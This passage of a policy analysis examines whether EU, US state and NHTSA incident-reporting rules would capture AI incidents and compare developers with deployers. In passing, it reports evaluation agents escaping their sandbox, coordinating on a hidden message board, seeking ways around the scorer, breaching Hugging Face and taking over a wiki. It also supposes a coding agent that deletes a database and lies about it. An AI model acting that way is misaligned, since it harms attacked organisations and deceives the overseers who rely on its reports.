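The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026.

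For now, the EU's incident-reporting requirement applies to almost nothing in practice. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the postponement of the high-risk rules includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. These start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a provider can argue that it legally has no high-risk system and so nothing to report. The law firm Pinsent Masons seems to read the delay the same way, since it lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules affected.

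The delay explicitly covers Article 26, which requires deployers to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident. The article also requires them to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Investigators would need these logs to find out what went wrong.

Many systems may never come under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that a high-risk system already in service when the rules start will be covered only if its design changes significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that a hiring system on the market before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The first official figures on high-risk systems will therefore leave out most of the older ones. Critics also fear that companies will rush risky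 systems onto the market before the deadline.

### Would the laws have caught the Hugging Face breach?

California's law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

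The first reason is incomplete. Nobody was hurt, and no published account suggests a loss near $1 billion, but the law's fourth trigger, a model deceiving its developer, doesn't require injury.

The second reason is doubtful. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth trigger, and only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skill. A regulator could argue that the agents' secret message board and their search for ways around the scorer were deception aimed at the developer's controls and monitoring.

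The regulator would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which closely matches one part of the definition. OpenAI could reply that the agents took limited data and did nothing that came close to killing 50 people. Both readings are reasonable, but a company deciding for itself whether to report would probably choose the second. OpenAI did tell Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

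New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and they would have raised the same doubts because they have the same triggers. New York could eventually remove some of those doubts. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the state's new office can write rules that require additional reporting.

Article 55 is the most likely of these laws to have required a report. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, counts cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies must report within five days. But the breach would have to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, perhaps because the agents did serious harm to property or obtained personal data. The main model in the attack was also internal, so it might be exempt. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces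 an exemption for models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". The exemption is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

Hennis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a serious-incident report under the AI Act. The article came out on September 8, so the report could concern either the Hugging Face attack or the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, which became news four days earlier. If Hennis is right that the law may not have required the report, even an official record can depend partly on a company's willingness to report.

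Article 73 would not have applied. A hacking test at a developer isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the classification rules had not taken effect anyway.

None of the American laws clearly requires a developer to search its old logs. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. If the break-in had qualified as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day reporting period would have started in August, and it would not have started at all if nobody had looked.

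### Why the state records will lean towards developers

In all three states, the form for critical safety incidents has a field for whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. This field comes close to recording where the incident happened, and none of the main public databases has a label that records this as directly. If California broke down its yearly total by this field, it could produce the first official comparison of incidents inside and outside developers. The law neither requires nor forbids such a breakdown.

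But even that comparison would be misleading. Developers have to report a critical safety incident involving one of their frontier models even if a customer was using it. They often won't know about these incidents, though, because they see much less of customers' work than of their own. Customers have no duty to report. Members of the public may report incidents, but the authorities don't have to review their reports.

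The reporting triggers add to the imbalance. Only the fourth requires no actual harm, and it covers deception of the developer, which developers are best placed to see in their own tests and internal work. No equivalent trigger covers a model that deceives a customer. If a coding agent deletes a firm's database and lies about it, nobody has to file a report unless the incident meets one of the other thresholds.

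Suppose that in one year frontier models seriously deceive their developers ten times in internal use, a customer's agent causes one death, and smaller models unfairly refuse loans to 5,000 people. If every developer found and reported what the law covers, California would receive 11 reports, and 91% of them would be about internal use. We could learn almost nothing from that figure about where AI harms come from. The formula for correcting uneven reporting couldn't fix it, because an unfair refusal has zero chance of entering this record.

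Most incidents in the public databases would be missing for similar reasons. A single voice-cloning scam would rarely reach the billion-dollar damage threshold, and many of the tools involved are probably too small to count as frontier models. Suicides that families blame on chatbots might not count either, since it is unclear whether a harmful conversation is a "loss of control". The EU's wider definition, which includes indirect harm to health, could cover some of them.

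When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI bill, he objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he later signed, has the same focus. Its supporters can argue that the legislature wanted early warning of disasters, and that starting with a few powerful companies is sensible for that purpose. That seems right, but it also means that the resulting reports can't provide a complete count of AI harms. For example, if California's first summary contains no critical safety incidents, that will not show that developers' agents stayed under control in 2026.

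The EU's record could become more balanced after 2027. The AI Office would receive reports about powerful general-purpose models, while national authorities would receive reports about hiring, credit and other high-risk uses. An unfair credit-scoring model could then appear in an official record if somebody noticed the pattern in its scores. But combining the two sets of reports would count some incidents twice and still leave gaps. Most incidents with self-driving cars, for instance, would probably be missing, because the AI Act largely leaves vehicles to other laws.

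### What crash reports can and cannot show

The United States has required nationwide reports about one kind of AI system since 2021. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and automated-vehicle operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A 2025 amendment gave them five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes.

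The biggest difference from the state AI laws is that NHTSA publishes a file with a row for each report, including the company, the vehicle, the place and the injuries. Companies can ask the agency to withhold confidential business information, and some have kept back the written description of what happened. Outsiders can still check and sort the data, which they could not do with an anonymised total.

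With these reports, the public does not have to trust a company's own choice of which crashes to mention. Mengesha and colleagues used them to estimate that crashes per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025. Waymo's researchers have combined them with the company's mileage to compare its cars with human drivers, and NHTSA has used them to decide which vehicles to investigate.

The order has well-known faults, and NHTSA lists several of them itself:

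- Companies learn about crashes in different ways. A car that automatically sends data to its manufacturer makes a crash much more likely to appear than one that relies on a customer's complaint.
- Several companies may report the same crash, so the number of reports can exceed the number of crashes.
- Early reports can be incomplete, and NHTSA does not verify all the details.
- The published crash data do not include the miles driven, so they cannot produce a rate without figures from elsewhere.

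Companies can also break reporting rules. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months late.

Even this order does not make incidents with systems operated by developers fully comparable to incidents with systems operated by customers. Companies operate robotaxis themselves, while customers drive cars with driver assistance, but the manufacturer must still report crashes of those cars. NHTSA therefore receives reports of both kinds of crash in much the same format, which is an improvement on the AI laws. But companies must report fairly minor crashes of automated vehicles and only more serious ones involving driver assistance, so comparing the raw totals would make robotaxis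 look worse than they are.

### Proposals, and the case against more reporting

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They identify seven choices that the designers of such a system have to make:

- what the system is for
- who sends reports and who receives them
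- which types of incident to include
- whether to include near misses as well as actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

Whether incident reporting should be voluntary or compulsory depends on its purpose. A voluntary, confidential system may work best for learning from mistakes. Counting incidents requires compulsory reporting, because otherwise the total will mostly reflect who was willing to take part.

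*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggests that Congress could create a federal reporting system. Thallam blames the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If he is right, reports could help companies find and fix such faults and help others avoid them. However, a system that covered only testing failures would improve the record of developers' incidents but not of customers' incidents.

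A federal system could also partly replace the state ones. All three states let developers follow a federal standard instead if it is at least as strict and the state has officially accepted it. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California's law does not, so California's yearly summary could become less complete. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois would accept a federal system only if it also included independent audits.

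Critics of compulsory reporting worry about its cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that advised the state's governor, argues that a company pays for a report only when something goes wrong, that regulators can ask for less paperwork about minor events, and that reporting can prevent costly incidents and recalls. This is convincing for a few large developers but less so for millions of small businesses that use AI, since each would need to know the rules and keep suitable records even if it never had an incident.

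Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A detailed report about a break-in could help someone repeat it, and the California Legislature gave a similar reason for exempting reports from public-records requests. But a state can withhold technical details and still publish the number of break-ins, their settings and the type of harm. NHTSA, for example, publishes individual crash reports with some fields withheld.

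The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory reporting penalises companies for being candid. A company that looks carefully for incidents will find more of them, and its reports may help people who want to sue it. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the reports and can also seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. Developers might reasonably respond by looking for incidents less carefully.

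NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others in American aviation, separately from the regulator that can suspend a pilot's licence. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule could protect AI companies that report quickly and honestly, while leaving injured people free to sue using other evidence. But NASA warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because they are voluntary. Protecting AI companies from penalties would therefore help show where AI incidents come from only if reporting were also compulsory.

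### A system that could compare developers and deployers

A fair comparison needs the same reporting trigger for everyone, based on what happened rather than who was responsible. For agents, the trigger might be any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system, or any unauthorised deletion of live data. An evaluator, a developer and a bank would then report the same event in the same way. Reporting only catastrophes would leave too few cases to compare.

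The report form also affects what the records can show. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a template with fields for how people were actually using the AI system, how much autonomy it had, which external tools it could access, what safeguards applied and who was affected. To help compare where incidents come from, the form should also record who put the system to work and whether this was for a test, a developer's internal work or a customer's task. If a developer, a deployer and a victim all reported the same break-in, a shared incident number would keep it from being counted as three incidents.

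Companies would also have to report exposure, so regulators could compare developers' risky test runs with deployers' risky tasks. To keep costs down, regulators could ask only the largest deployers for full figures and survey a random sample of the rest.

Even then, developers would probably notice more of their own incidents than deployers would of theirs. Independent audits could measure this difference by taking random samples of logs from both, looking for incidents and checking how many the companies had reported. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit from 2028, but these audits will focus on their safety frameworks and not on whether they have reported every incident.

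Suppose auditors find 20 incidents in developers' logs and 20 in deployers' logs, and the developers had reported 15 of theirs and the deployers five. The capture probabilities would be roughly 75% and 25%. If the official record held 150 incidents from developers and 100 from deployers, the actual numbers would be about 200 and 400. Developers would account for 60% of the reports but about a third of the incidents.
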